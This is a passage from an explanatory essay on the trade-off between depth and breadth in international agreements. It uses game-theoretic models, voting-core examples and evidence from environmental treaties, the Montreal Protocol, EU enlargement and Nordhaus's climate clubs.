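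An example using the model's formulas gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose ten countries share a carbon stock of 100 units. Each weighs its own emissions against conserving the stock, and the weight on its own emissions ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across countries, averaging 0.5. An organisation that knew these weights would set quotas between 4 and 6 units, averaging 5. If it has to rely on what countries report, it must set the same quota for all. When countries lose nothing by staying out, that quota has to be about 9.4 units, which is what the least willing country would emit outside the agreement. The ten countries would then use up about 94 units of the stock instead of 50.

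A penalty for staying out lets the organisation tighten the common quota, and a very large penalty brings it down to 5 units. But the penalty alone can't make countries report their costs truthfully, because a country that lies still belongs to the agreement and meets its quota. So in the model, the organisation also checks some of the claims and expels any country it catches lying, which then faces the penalty for being outside. A country with a one in ten chance of being caught will be honest if its loss from expulsion would be more than roughly ten times its gain from lying. McAllister and Schnakenberg proved that any amount of investigation, however small, is enough to achieve the ideal set of quotas if the penalty is large enough.

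This strong result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the organisation observes emissions perfectly, cares equally about the welfare of all countries, and can harm a country by expelling it. McAllister and Schnakenberg concede that a real organisation may be reluctant to investigate its most powerful members. Existing climate agreements have procedures for checking reports, but governments often use them to check compliance, whereas the model requires someone to check how much an emissions cut would cost.

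The Paris Agreement went further towards separate obligations by letting each country choose its own target. That removes one obstacle to membership, but it also makes it easy for a country to promise only what it was going to do anyway, in which case the agreement gains a member without becoming deeper.

### What environmental treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted each treaty's ratifications by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They thought a single scale of depth was too simple, so they recorded from each text whether the treaty had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help. They estimated how each feature was related to the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's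 subject and how long it had been open to new members.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets or standards | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
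| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |
| Use of an existing secretariat | 16% fewer | No |

Bernauer and colleagues had expected monitoring and enforcement to discourage countries from joining, and a secretariat to attract them. They suggested that treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious in other ways. When they excluded protocols, leaving 143 stand-alone treaties, the effect of a secretariat was no longer significant, but their main results held. They concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

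The drop for numerical targets is the clearest sign of a trade-off. The two climate agreements show the same pattern. The framework convention, which had no binding targets, had 170 ratifications, while the Kyoto Protocol had 109. But the Montreal Protocol had 164 ratifications even though it combined numerical targets with enforcement. It also had a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals it controlled. This fits Gilligan's view that founders can bring in reluctant states without loosening the rules for everyone else, here by paying some of those states' costs.

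The 648 percent figure is too large to take literally. Negotiators are most likely to promise aid when they need poor countries to join, so the same need may explain both the aid and the high membership. The sample also included some agreements of mainly regional interest, such as a European convention on transporting animals. Few countries elsewhere had much reason to ratify such agreements, and negotiators would have had little reason to offer them aid. But Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance mattered most to the poorest countries, as we would expect if the money attracts them.

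The finding on enforcement is weaker than it first appears. The margin of error around the 6 percent estimate runs from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 44 percent more, so a fairly large deterrent effect remains possible. Bernauer and colleagues also gave treaties with severe penalties the same score as those with token penalties, and said they could not rule out that most enforcement provisions in their sample were little more than nominal. Countries willing to sign a treaty with token penalties might still avoid one with severe penalties.

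The study also covers only finished treaties. If negotiators expected a strict rule to drive countries away, they may have removed it before any country could refuse it, so even a severe trade-off between depth and membership might barely show in the treaties that resulted. Bernauer and colleagues accepted that they had therefore probably underestimated how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter countries.

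Even an accurate count of ratifications would measure only breadth. Many of the 109 countries that had ratified Kyoto had no emission target, because the targets applied only to industrialised countries. Others may have ratified because they were already doing what the treaty required, the selection problem von Stein found in the IMF's rules on payments. The features in the study don't show how much members changed their behaviour either. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, tries to measure depth in practice by estimating how much more two countries trade with each other when both are members.

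## Why might starting deep with a few members work?

Founders who worry that new members will weaken their agreement can choose when to admit them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom based their case for starting small on "sequential construction", in which a few keen states write a treaty and admit less keen states later. Their model gives every member the same obligation, as do the voting models that Gilligan criticised.

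### The levels that no majority can overturn

The argument depends on how a group changes its own rules. Suppose a treaty has 31 member states, ranked from the keenest on cooperation (state 1) to the least keen (state 31), and changing it takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes. Suppose also that each state wants the treaty as close as possible to its own ideal level of cooperation. If the treaty is at state 11's ideal level, 20 states would like to loosen it, which is one vote too few. If it is at state 21's ideal level, 20 states would like to tighten it, which is also one too few. Voting theorists call the range between these two levels the core, because no sufficient majority can overturn a treaty within it.

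A treaty inside the core can survive even when most of its members would like to change it, so its starting point matters. Suppose all 31 states join at once, when most of them want little cooperation, and come to want more over the years. The core moves towards stricter levels, but the treaty doesn't change until state 21's ideal point reaches the treaty's level. From then on there are 21 votes for a stricter treaty, but only as strict as state 21 would like, however much cooperation the first 20 states want.

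### Admitting less keen states later

Gradual admission leaves the treaty at the strict end of the core instead. Suppose five founders start with a treaty at the third ideal point, the middle of their preferences, and then admit ten less keen states one by one. Changing the treaty always takes two-thirds of the current members. The founders admit a state only when its joining would immediately benefit the existing members, not in the hope that membership will make it more cooperative.

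To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the treaty requires every member to cut its pollution by the same percentage. State 1 wants a cut of 20 percent, state 2 wants 19, and so on down to state 15, which wants 6. The founders start with a cut of 18 percent, which is what state 3 wants.

| Members | Votes needed to change the treaty | Members who want a smaller cut | What happens to the required cut |
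|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Stays at 18% |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | Stays at 18% |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | Falls to 17% |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | Falls to 16% |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | Falls to 15% |

The sixth, seventh and eighth members all want a looser treaty but don't have enough votes until the ninth joins. Even then they can loosen it only to state 4's ideal point, because beyond that state 4 sides with the founders who oppose further loosening. The same happens when the twelfth and fifteenth members join, and the treaty ends at the sixth ideal point. With a simple majority it would have ended at the eighth, which is 13 percent.

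Each admission also has to benefit existing members. If all states emit the same amount and outsiders cut nothing, nine members cutting by 17 percent remove more pollution than eight cutting by 18 percent. Admitting a fifteenth state adds almost nothing, because fourteen cuts of 16 percent total 224 percent of one state's emissions, and fifteen cuts of 15 percent total 225 percent. If the fifteenth state would have cut by 2 percent anyway, the others would do better to leave it out.

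Now suppose all fifteen states join at the start, when only the five keenest want any cut. A cut needs ten votes, so the treaty requires none at first. As the other ten states come to favor cuts, the treaty requires only as much as the tenth-keenest state will accept, which ends up at 11 percent. The states end up with the same preferences as under gradual admission, but the required cut is four percentage points smaller.

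The size of this difference depends on the voting rule:

| Majority needed to change the treaty | All fifteen join at the start | Five founders admit the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13% | 13% |
| Two-thirds | 11% | 15% |
| Unanimity | 6% | 18% |

Under simple majority rule, the order makes no difference because the core shrinks to a single point, the middle state's ideal. Order matters most under a consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision. The founders can keep their treaty at 18 percent permanently, while the inclusive treaty can deepen only when its least willing member agrees. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe their result as an unusual kind of "structure-induced equilibrium", an outcome that depends on the voting procedure as well as on what the members want.

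These figures assume that members revise the treaty often and in small steps. If an inclusive treaty stayed at 5 percent for years and its members then renegotiated it all at once, the ten keenest states would all prefer 15 percent to 5. Even state 10's ideal, 11, is closer to 15 than to 5. A single large renegotiation could therefore take the inclusive treaty as far as the gradual one.

The two-thirds rule that protects the founders also makes it harder for them to tighten the treaty. Once fifteen states belong to a treaty that requires 15 percent, a stricter version needs ten votes, and only five states want one. If scientists discovered that the pollutant was twice as dangerous as they had thought, the founders would have to win over five more members before they could tighten the treaty.

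The model also covers only what the treaty requires, not whether members comply. Downs points out that when an agreement regulates something like pollution, each member has less reason to punish a violator as membership grows. The agreement could then become shallower in practice while its text stays just as strict.

### Tests on the European Community and the environment

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tested their argument with data from the history of the European Union and from twenty environmental agreements. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, grew from six members to twelve between 1973 and 1986, and by 1986 it was moving from a customs union towards a single market.

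The Community shows that an organisation can widen and deepen at the same time, but it is much harder to show that the order of admission was the reason. A rise in trade among the members would not prove it, because a country that expects to join may start trading more with them beforehand, or may have been moving toward closer trade anyway. To isolate the effect of starting with six states, researchers would need to know what rules twelve states would have written together in the 1950s.

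The environmental evidence has other problems. Its sample of twenty agreements is small. Deciding how much a treaty has changed behaviour, and whether it started small, also requires judgement. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could count as either small or broad. People who know the theory may favour it in these judgements without noticing.

A sample of existing agreements also favours those that survived. A strict agreement that attracted no new members and collapsed is unlikely to appear in the sample, whereas a weak convention can last for decades because its members have to do so little. Even if the surviving agreements that started small are deeper than the rest, founders can't infer from this how likely a new one is to succeed.

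Founders may start small when they already want strict rules, in which case the agreement would have been fairly deep whatever order they chose. Enforcement may also account for some of the depth that the order of admission seems to explain. Downs himself found a link between depth and penalties, and he presented evidence that organisations such as the European Union strengthened their enforcement as they deepened.

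Founders who start with strict rules also need to know whether those rules will keep other states out. Downs used data from twenty-one environmental agreements to argue that penalties are less of an obstacle to gaining members than critics of enforcement had believed. If he was right, an agreement that starts small with strong penalties can still grow.

### Did enlargement slow the European Union?

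The European Union's later growth is a harder case for the idea because it was hardly gradual. Ten states joined on a single day in 2004, and three more had followed by 2013. But in the model, whether newcomers join one at a time matters less than whether the founders have written the rules before the newcomers can vote. In the fifteen-state example, admitting all ten newcomers together would also leave the treaty at 15 percent, as long as members still changed it in small steps.

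The EU kept making laws after its 2004 enlargement, although many people had expected the new members to bring law-making to a halt. Toshkov (2017), in *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity*, examined the number of laws and the time each took. He found a modest fall in directives, the laws that set goals for each member to write into its own legislation. The Council of Ministers, where the member governments vote, adopted 276 directives, alone or with the European Parliament, in the five years before the enlargement, 220 in the next five years and 206 in the five after that. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted slightly more directives of its own than before. Regulations, which apply directly, fell from 1,275 to 827 before the new members arrived and rose a little afterwards.

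Directives also passed faster. More than 60 percent of those proposed after the 2004 enlargement became law within two years, compared with just under half of those proposed earlier. Toshkov thinks part of this improvement came from the growing use of early deals between the Council and the Parliament.

He also checked whether the newcomers acted as a bloc. Of 115 disputed issues from EU negotiations, the twelve states that joined in 2004 and 2007 took similar positions on 79. The final decision was close to their position in only about half of these. Even when they agreed on keeping the existing policy, they failed to protect it in 15 of 28 cases. Voting records showed a separate eastern group only on environmental policy.

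Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, reached the opposite conclusion about speed. They examined all the directives, regulations and decisions that the Commission proposed from 1976 to 2006, and found that a larger membership slowed law-making. They argue that each decision is harder to organise with more members. Because their data stop less than three years after the 2004 enlargement, they are better evidence about earlier enlargements than about this one. The two results are compatible if the EU found ways to make up for the delay.

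Changes to its procedures may have helped the EU deepen as it gained members. According to Nugent (2015), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, every round of enlargement except the first helped improve the EU's ability to make decisions by prompting treaty changes and other reforms. Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014), in *Wider and deeper?*, argue that the effect of a new member depends on how its preferences compare with those of existing members. A reluctant newcomer may cause gridlock in the short term, but this can push governments into reforms that allow deeper integration later. *The enlargement of international organizations* adds that the EU responded to pressure to include more states with reforms that strengthened members' self-discipline and their surveillance of one another.

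The fifteen-state example leaves this out because its voting rule never changes. As Ehin explains in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (2025), the Council now decides mainly by a qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An easier majority helps keen members tighten the rules, but it also makes the rules easier to loosen, which is a risk for the founders. The EU's founders have some further protection, since normally only the Commission can propose a law.

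None of this research measures depth directly. Toshkov admits that counting laws doesn't show how important each one is, and that officials may not propose a measure they expect to fail. Members also don't always carry out the laws the EU passes. In 2015 the Council outvoted several eastern members to adopt a plan for relocating refugees, and the EU's top court later ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had failed to carry it out. Toshkov also accepts that he cannot separate the effects of enlargement from those of other changes after 2004. His evidence is good enough to rule out paralysis, which was the main fear, but a smaller EU might still have integrated further.

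### What gradual admission requires

The model works only if outsiders come to want more cooperation, and nothing in the founders' plan makes them do so. They must also prefer joining to enjoying cleaner air without making cuts themselves. If the ten outsiders in the example never become keener, the five founders' cuts of 18 percent reduce total pollution by only 6 percent. That is still better than the inclusive treaty, under which cuts would have stayed at zero, but it is a poor result if the plan was for all fifteen to join.

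The founders must also be able to decide who enters and judge applicants well. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin simulated what happens when they judge badly in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*. In the simulation, members have positions on a line from 1 to 100 and vote on one applicant in each of 150 rounds. They can't see exactly where an applicant stands, and they make larger errors about applicants who are further from them. A member votes yes if it believes the newcomer would shift the organisation's decisions towards its own position. Successful applicants vote in later rounds, so an early mistake can lead to others.

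Gray and colleagues ran this simulation 300 times for each of 100 founding groups of 4 to 30 members. The middle member's position moved most when the founding group was small and split into separate clusters. They conclude that even one or two unusual members can gradually pull an otherwise similar group towards themselves, because those members support applicants who resemble them. Requiring a larger majority for admission reduced the number of newcomers. They are less clear about which groups expand most, since their statistical results point to divided groups, while one of their summary propositions points to small groups with similar members.

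This pessimistic picture depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that members gain nothing from having another state cooperate with them, so they never enlarge unless some of them have made a mistake. In the fifteen-state example, an extra member is usually valuable and the founders can tell when to admit it. Most real organisations probably fall between these two cases.

Existing members sometimes misjudge an applicant. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, began in 1991 with a programme of market reform and later admitted Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister complained that the members had wrongly thought they could influence Chávez. The European Union examines its applicants much more thoroughly, and they have to negotiate over some 170,000 pages of existing law. Yet The Loop's *The key question for the EU is not whether to enlarge* cites Hungary as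 a warning about overestimating a candidate's democratic credentials. Checking an applicant also can't reveal what its future governments will want, and those governments will have a vote once the state is a member.

Founders who regret admitting one member may stop admitting others. The United States and Canada had a trade agreement in force from 1989 and brought in Mexico five years later to form the North American Free Trade Agreement. Chile, which had opened its markets earlier than the rest of Latin America, was expected to join next. But in the agreement's first year Mexico suffered an uprising, the assassination of a presidential candidate and a currency collapse, and the United States had to organise a rescue. Congress turned against further expansion, and in 1998 it voted 243 to 180 against giving President Clinton the negotiating powers he wanted. Chile never joined, although it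 seems to have been ready. Gray and colleagues blame the founders' misjudgement of Mexico, but American politics was also becoming more protectionist.

Founders may also use their control of entry for other purposes. Britain under Margaret Thatcher pressed the European Community to admit the new democracies of eastern Europe, and the usual explanation is that she expected a wider Community to integrate more slowly. Davis and Pratt (2020) studied the membership of 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014 and found that security ties influenced which states joined, both at the founding and later. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* explains that vague entry rules let members admit allies easily while delaying rivals or demanding more from them. The first states admitted may therefore be the founders' allies, who are not necessarily the states that most want strict rules.

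Security may be the hardest field for gradual admission, because an arms agreement often depends on particular states taking part. Five keen countries can cut their pollution and do some good before anyone else joins. But if they dismantle their missiles while a hostile neighbour keeps its own, they may be in more danger, and the neighbour has less reason to join.

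## Why would outsiders join a strict agreement later?

Gradual admission fails if outsiders prefer to enjoy the cleaner air that members pay for without joining. A simple economic model of this free riding predicts poor prospects for founders who plan to start with a strict agreement among a few countries.

### The three-country limit

Suppose *n* identical countries share a pollution problem. Each gains *a* from every unit of pollution that anyone removes, and pays *q*²/2 to remove *q* units itself. An outsider removes pollution until the next unit would cost it more than it gains, which happens at *a* units. Members count one another's gains as well as their own, so in an agreement of *m* members each removes *am* units.

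Now suppose one member leaves. It goes back to removing *a* units, which saves it *a*²(*m*² − 1)/2. Because it removes less itself, it loses *a*²(*m* − 1) in cleaner air. The remaining members no longer count its gains, so each of them removes *a* units less, and this costs the leaver another *a*²(*m* − 1). Staying in is worthwhile only if the two losses are at least as large as the saving:

2*a*²(*m* − 1) ≥ *a*²(*m*² − 1)/2

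This simplifies to *m*² − 4*m* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0, which no number above three satisfies. Harstad (2024) derives the same limit in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the economics of climate agreements. The size of the benefit cancels out, because members who gain more from cooperation also ask more of one another. The number of countries in the world doesn't matter either.

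With ten countries and *a* = 1, the figures look like this:

| Members | Total pollution removed | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without an agreement, the ten countries remove 10 units in total and each gets 9.5. All of them would be far better off in an agreement of ten, but each would do better still if it stayed out while the other nine cooperated. All ten countries want the same thing, so the problem is not caused by reluctant members.

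The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that benefits rise in a straight line with effort while costs rise with its square. Harstad notes that other cost and benefit curves can support larger agreements. The second is that the remaining members carry on after a departure, with only slightly smaller cuts. The model also rules out penalties and payments. Real agreements often have far more than three members, partly because many agreements require little of them.

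The model also assumes that existing members cut more whenever another country joins, which makes joining late more attractive. But founders who start deep usually write a fixed rule and invite others to accept it. If three founders have fixed their cuts at 3 units each, a fourth country that accepts the rule incurs 4 more in costs and gains only 2 from its own extra cuts, while no other country cuts more in return.

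### Punishing one country or ending the agreement

Members could threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone leaves. In the ten-country example, a member would get 50 by staying and 9.5 if its exit ended the agreement, so it would stay if it believed the threat. But once it had left, the other nine could get 41.5 each by continuing and only 9.5 each by abandoning the agreement, so they would lose by carrying out the threat. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) compares threats of this kind to a doomsday device.

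*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, bases a theory of treaty failure on the difference between two deterrents to defection. "Collective reciprocity" is the threat that the whole agreement will fail, and "club reciprocity" is a penalty that falls only on the defector. Collective reciprocity works best in small groups, where one departure might bring the agreement down. Members can use club reciprocity in a large group because they can penalize a defector while continuing to cooperate themselves.

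A less drastic possibility is that one departure leads to others, and Harstad points out that a farsighted country may stay in because it expects this. Suppose each member in the ten-country example assumes that, if it leaves, others will keep leaving until nobody else wants to go. An agreement of five is then stable, because a departure would reduce it to three and the first leaver would end up with 15.5 instead of 17.5. An agreement of eight is stable for the same reason, but agreements of nine and ten still are not. Foresight can therefore partly replace a penalty, provided governments expect other members to follow the first one out.

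### What members can offer or withhold

A targeted penalty needs an excludable benefit, meaning a benefit of cooperation that members can withhold from outsiders. Examples include access to markets and, under the Nonproliferation Treaty, help with civilian nuclear power. Cleaner air is not excludable, so environmental negotiators usually have to link it to a benefit that is.

Adding a penalty of *p* that every member imposes on each outsider lets the model show how large the benefit has to be. To keep a member from leaving an agreement of *m* countries, *p* has to be at least *a*²(*m* − 3)/2. With *a* = 1, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to bring in a fourth country, and 3.5 is enough to bring in all ten. The total penalty on an outsider grows with each new member, which helps an agreement that starts small. But if *a* doubles, the cuts required of each member double and the necessary penalty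 quadruples.

Trade restrictions are the most obvious way to penalize countries that stay out, and the exporters they hurt may lobby for membership. The international convention on Atlantic tuna restricts imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The owners of these ships pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and several others reformed their fisheries and became members.

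Payments can have the same effect without the hostility. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that would reward countries for joining, staying in and cutting emissions as promised. But payments create their own problems. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. Someone also has to provide the money. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds in a model that rewards work best while few countries cooperate, and that penalties become useful once cooperation reaches a certain level. Rewards would therefore suit founders who start with few members, if they can afford to pay them.

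Cheaper technology reduces what an outsider loses by joining. In the example with a fixed rule of 3 units, the fourth country loses 2 by joining. If the members' research halves the cost of removing pollution, the country loses only 0.25, because it would now remove 2 units even without joining. A small penalty or payment could then be enough to persuade it to join. Much of the country's improvement would come from the technology, though, rather than from joining. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* warns that governments may delay their own efforts while they wait for others to develop the technology.

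The threat of low investment in green technology can also support a larger agreement. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so other governments will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Governments that foresee this invest too little before talks. Harstad shows that members can use this problem to deter free riding. If one country stays out, the others sign a short agreement, hoping it will join next time. The approaching talks discourage investment, so emissions stay higher, which harms the outsider too.

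In Harstad's model, this can raise the three-country limit to 3 + 2*δ*/(*χ* − *δ*). Here *δ* is the weight countries give to the next period, and *χ*, which must exceed *δ*, is the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy. With *δ* at 0.9, the limit is twelve countries if *χ* is 1.1 but only four if *χ* is 2. The members must also prefer to wait for the missing country rather than lock in a long agreement without it. The model shows that large agreements are possible without trade penalties, but governments would have to coordinate on a subtle threat.

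### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone agreements used nearly all these inducements. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries promised to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got ten extra years. When the protocol took effect in 1989, its members accounted for more than four-fifths of world consumption.

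Countries could benefit from a healthier ozone layer without joining the Montreal Protocol, so its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals. They agreed to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a history of the negotiations by Benedick, the chief American negotiator. According to Benedick, the import ban was meant to encourage countries to join by denying outsiders a competitive advantage, and to discourage producers from moving to countries outside the protocol.

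At a 1990 meeting in London, the richer members agreed to set up the protocol's fund for developing countries. They promised more money if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The members were tightening the rules at the same time. In London they agreed to phase out the main chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Some companies that had opposed the original protocol now sold profitable substitutes and wanted stricter limits. The voting rules also helped, because a two-thirds majority can speed up the timetable for chemicals already controlled and bind even the members that voted against the change. Morin and colleagues count 19 amendments between 1990 and 2018, and 151 states that joined after the protocol took effect. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined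 the protocol.

Supporters of starting broad can point out that the weak Vienna Convention came before the Montreal Protocol, that the protocol's first targets were much weaker than its later ones, and that its founders already accounted for most of the problem. Supporters of starting deep can reply that the founders were a minority of the world's states, accepted binding cuts from the beginning, and used trade and money to bring in the rest. They can add that the convention was hardly a broad foundation, since it came into force only about three months before the protocol.

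Which side the protocol better supports depends on whether breadth means the number of states or their share of consumption. Its membership and obligations grew together, so it isn't evidence that either order is better, but it shows that founders can keep tightening an agreement as new members join.

It is also hard to say which inducement mattered most, because trade restrictions, money and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years. Morin and colleagues cite one study that found the trade measures were enough to make several countries join and another that disputes their effect.

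A later amendment offers a cleaner comparison. In 2016, at Kigali, the members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced some of the banned chemicals but strongly warm the climate. *Collective Reciprocity* compared participants' emissions with an average of non-participants' emissions, weighted to resemble the participants' earlier emissions. It found that the amendment sharply reduced hydrofluorocarbon emissions, but that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had no distinguishable effect on greenhouse gas emissions. The paper credits the targeted penalties that the amendment inherited. These may well be part of the reason, but replacing one family of industrial chemicals is also much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

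### Evidence from 647 agreements

Morin and colleagues examined whether the ozone case is typical. They studied 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, and counted how often members amended each one and how many countries joined after it took effect. They also recorded 48 types of provision that affect trade, of which 28 restrict economic activity and 20 make trade freer. Their estimates allow for each agreement's age and depth, using its length in words as a rough measure of depth.

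Each additional restrictive provision was associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more accessions. Provisions that made trade freer had no clear relationship with either. The associations for restrictive provisions remained when Morin and colleagues controlled for other features of the agreements and their founders. However, the estimate for accessions became less certain and fell by more than half once they controlled for the number of founding members.

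The link with amendments appeared only among agreements that had a formal procedure for making them. Amendments usually strengthened the rules. In a random sample of 183 amendments, about 60 percent clearly improved environmental governance, another 30 percent probably did, and 2 percent weakened protection. This evidence covers the depth of the written rules and doesn't show how deep the agreements were in practice.

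The study is weaker evidence about penalties on outsiders. Its restrictive provisions include limits on fishing, mining and other uses of natural resources, and 618 agreements had a provision of this kind. Only 23 regulated imports from non-members and 32 regulated exports to them. So the main result mostly concerns agreements that restrict business in some way, and few of these resemble the ozone protocol. Negotiators may also include restrictions when they already expect an agreement to grow. The researchers could not rule this out because they compared different agreements rather than tracking what happened when an agreement added a restriction.

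Agreements with a funding mechanism had about two and a half times as many accessions as those without one, but roughly half as many amendments, although the result for amendments was borderline. If the pattern is real, payments may do more to broaden an agreement than to deepen it, and the ozone fund would be an exception.

### Nordhaus's climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed trade penalties to deter countries from free riding on others' efforts to limit climate change. Members of his "climate club" agree on a minimum carbon price, which each country can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the club with a model of 15 world regions, based on economic data for 2011. The model searches for sets of members that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together.

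Suppose all the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. Nordhaus ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, including these:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any price tested | 0% | 0 |
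| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

When the club required a carbon price of $50, a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in. A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider the same. At middling tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 requirement than with a $50 one, because so few regions joined. Founders who ask for too much depth can therefore get less depth overall.

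Nordhaus's simulations don't show a small club growing. He chose the rules to attract many members at once, and he left open whether a real club would begin with a large conference or a few enthusiasts. He also ran some simulations without a tariff, starting with the countries that had binding targets under Kyoto, and every one of those clubs collapsed.

### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that outsiders never retaliate. Of the $44.1 billion that the United States gains by joining, $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs it can then charge the remaining outsiders. If retaliation wiped out this gain, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, but a trade war could easily cost more than that. With a 2 percent tariff, the United States gains $23 billion a year in the model as the club's only member, which the rest of the world probably would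 not accept. Retaliation is most dangerous to a small club because most of its trading partners are outsiders.

Nordhaus accepted that his uniform tariff would conflict with trade law, and proposed amending the law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But that would require the consent of many countries that the tariff is meant to pressure, so a club that starts small would first need a broad agreement on trade. Narrower restrictions have a better chance of being legal without an amendment, because trade law has exceptions that may cover some environmental measures. Nordhaus also warned that his proposal could damage the open trading system, and said it was worth adopting only if the benefits for the climate justified that risk.

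*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that strong enforcement is easier to adopt if a willing group agrees on it before reluctant states join, because those states would block it. This is one of the better arguments for starting deep. But fewer governments are willing to punish countries for staying out than to punish members for breaking promises, since outsiders never consented to the rules. Penalties on outsiders also work only if the group imposing them is fairly large and powerful, and the willing group may be too small.

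Concerns about fairness make these penalties harder to defend. South Africa joined in only 45 percent of Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, while the European Union joined in 83 percent. This is because South Africa's economy produces a lot of carbon, so it must pay heavily either to cut emissions or to stay out. Developing countries can also argue that rich countries caused most past emissions. Nordhaus suggested exempting countries until they reach middle income, but he ruled out payments between members. The ozone negotiators offered developing countries both extra time and money, which probably made their trade measures easier to accept.

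### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union now has a limited version of such a penalty. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, imported from January 2026. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so foreign governments have a reason to tax the carbon themselves and keep the revenue. Bourany (2024) describes the measure as a carbon tariff that could encourage trade partners to adopt climate policies, although the EU's stated purpose is to stop production from moving to places with weaker rules.

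Nordhaus's results suggest that the EU's carbon border charge will not draw many countries into an agreement. He found that charges based on the carbon in traded goods do little to increase participation, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. Foreign companies may also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The EU can defend the charge more easily than a uniform tariff because it resembles what European producers pay, but this also makes it a weaker incentive to join.

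The measure may do more to deepen climate policy inside the EU than outside it, because the EU is withdrawing free emission permits from the same industries as it phases in the charge. Researchers could test its effect on outsiders by comparing countries that sell a lot of steel and cement to Europe with similar countries that sell little. If the charge works, carbon prices should rise faster in the first group, and total emissions from these industries should fall faster, including emissions from goods not sold to Europe.

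## Why might starting broad and shallow work?

Founders who start with many members and weak obligations may believe that their agreement will immediately achieve more than a strict one that few countries would join. They may also believe that its members will strengthen it later. The first belief can be true even if the second is false. A government that accepts only the first still has reason to sign the weak agreement, but it should expect the obligations to stay weak.

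### How asking for less can achieve more

In the free-riding model, at most three countries stay in an agreement, because members have to cut more each time another country joins. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) considers what happens if members agree on modest cuts instead. An outsider removes *a* units of pollution, and each of the *m* members would normally remove *am*. If each member counts only a fraction *α* of the group's gains, it removes *αam* instead.

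Leaving now saves a member *a*²((*αm*)² − 1)/2 and costs it *a*²(*α*(2*m* − 1) − 1) in cleaner air, so it stays as long as:

(*αm*)² − 4*αm* + 1 + 2*α* ≤ 0

When *α* is 1, this is the condition that produced the three-country limit. Smaller values allow larger agreements:

| Share of the group's gains that members count (*α*) | Members that stay | Each member removes | Total removed beyond what members would do alone |
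|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3*a* | 6*a* |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3*a* | 12*a* |
| 0.25 | 14 | 3.5*a* | 35*a* |

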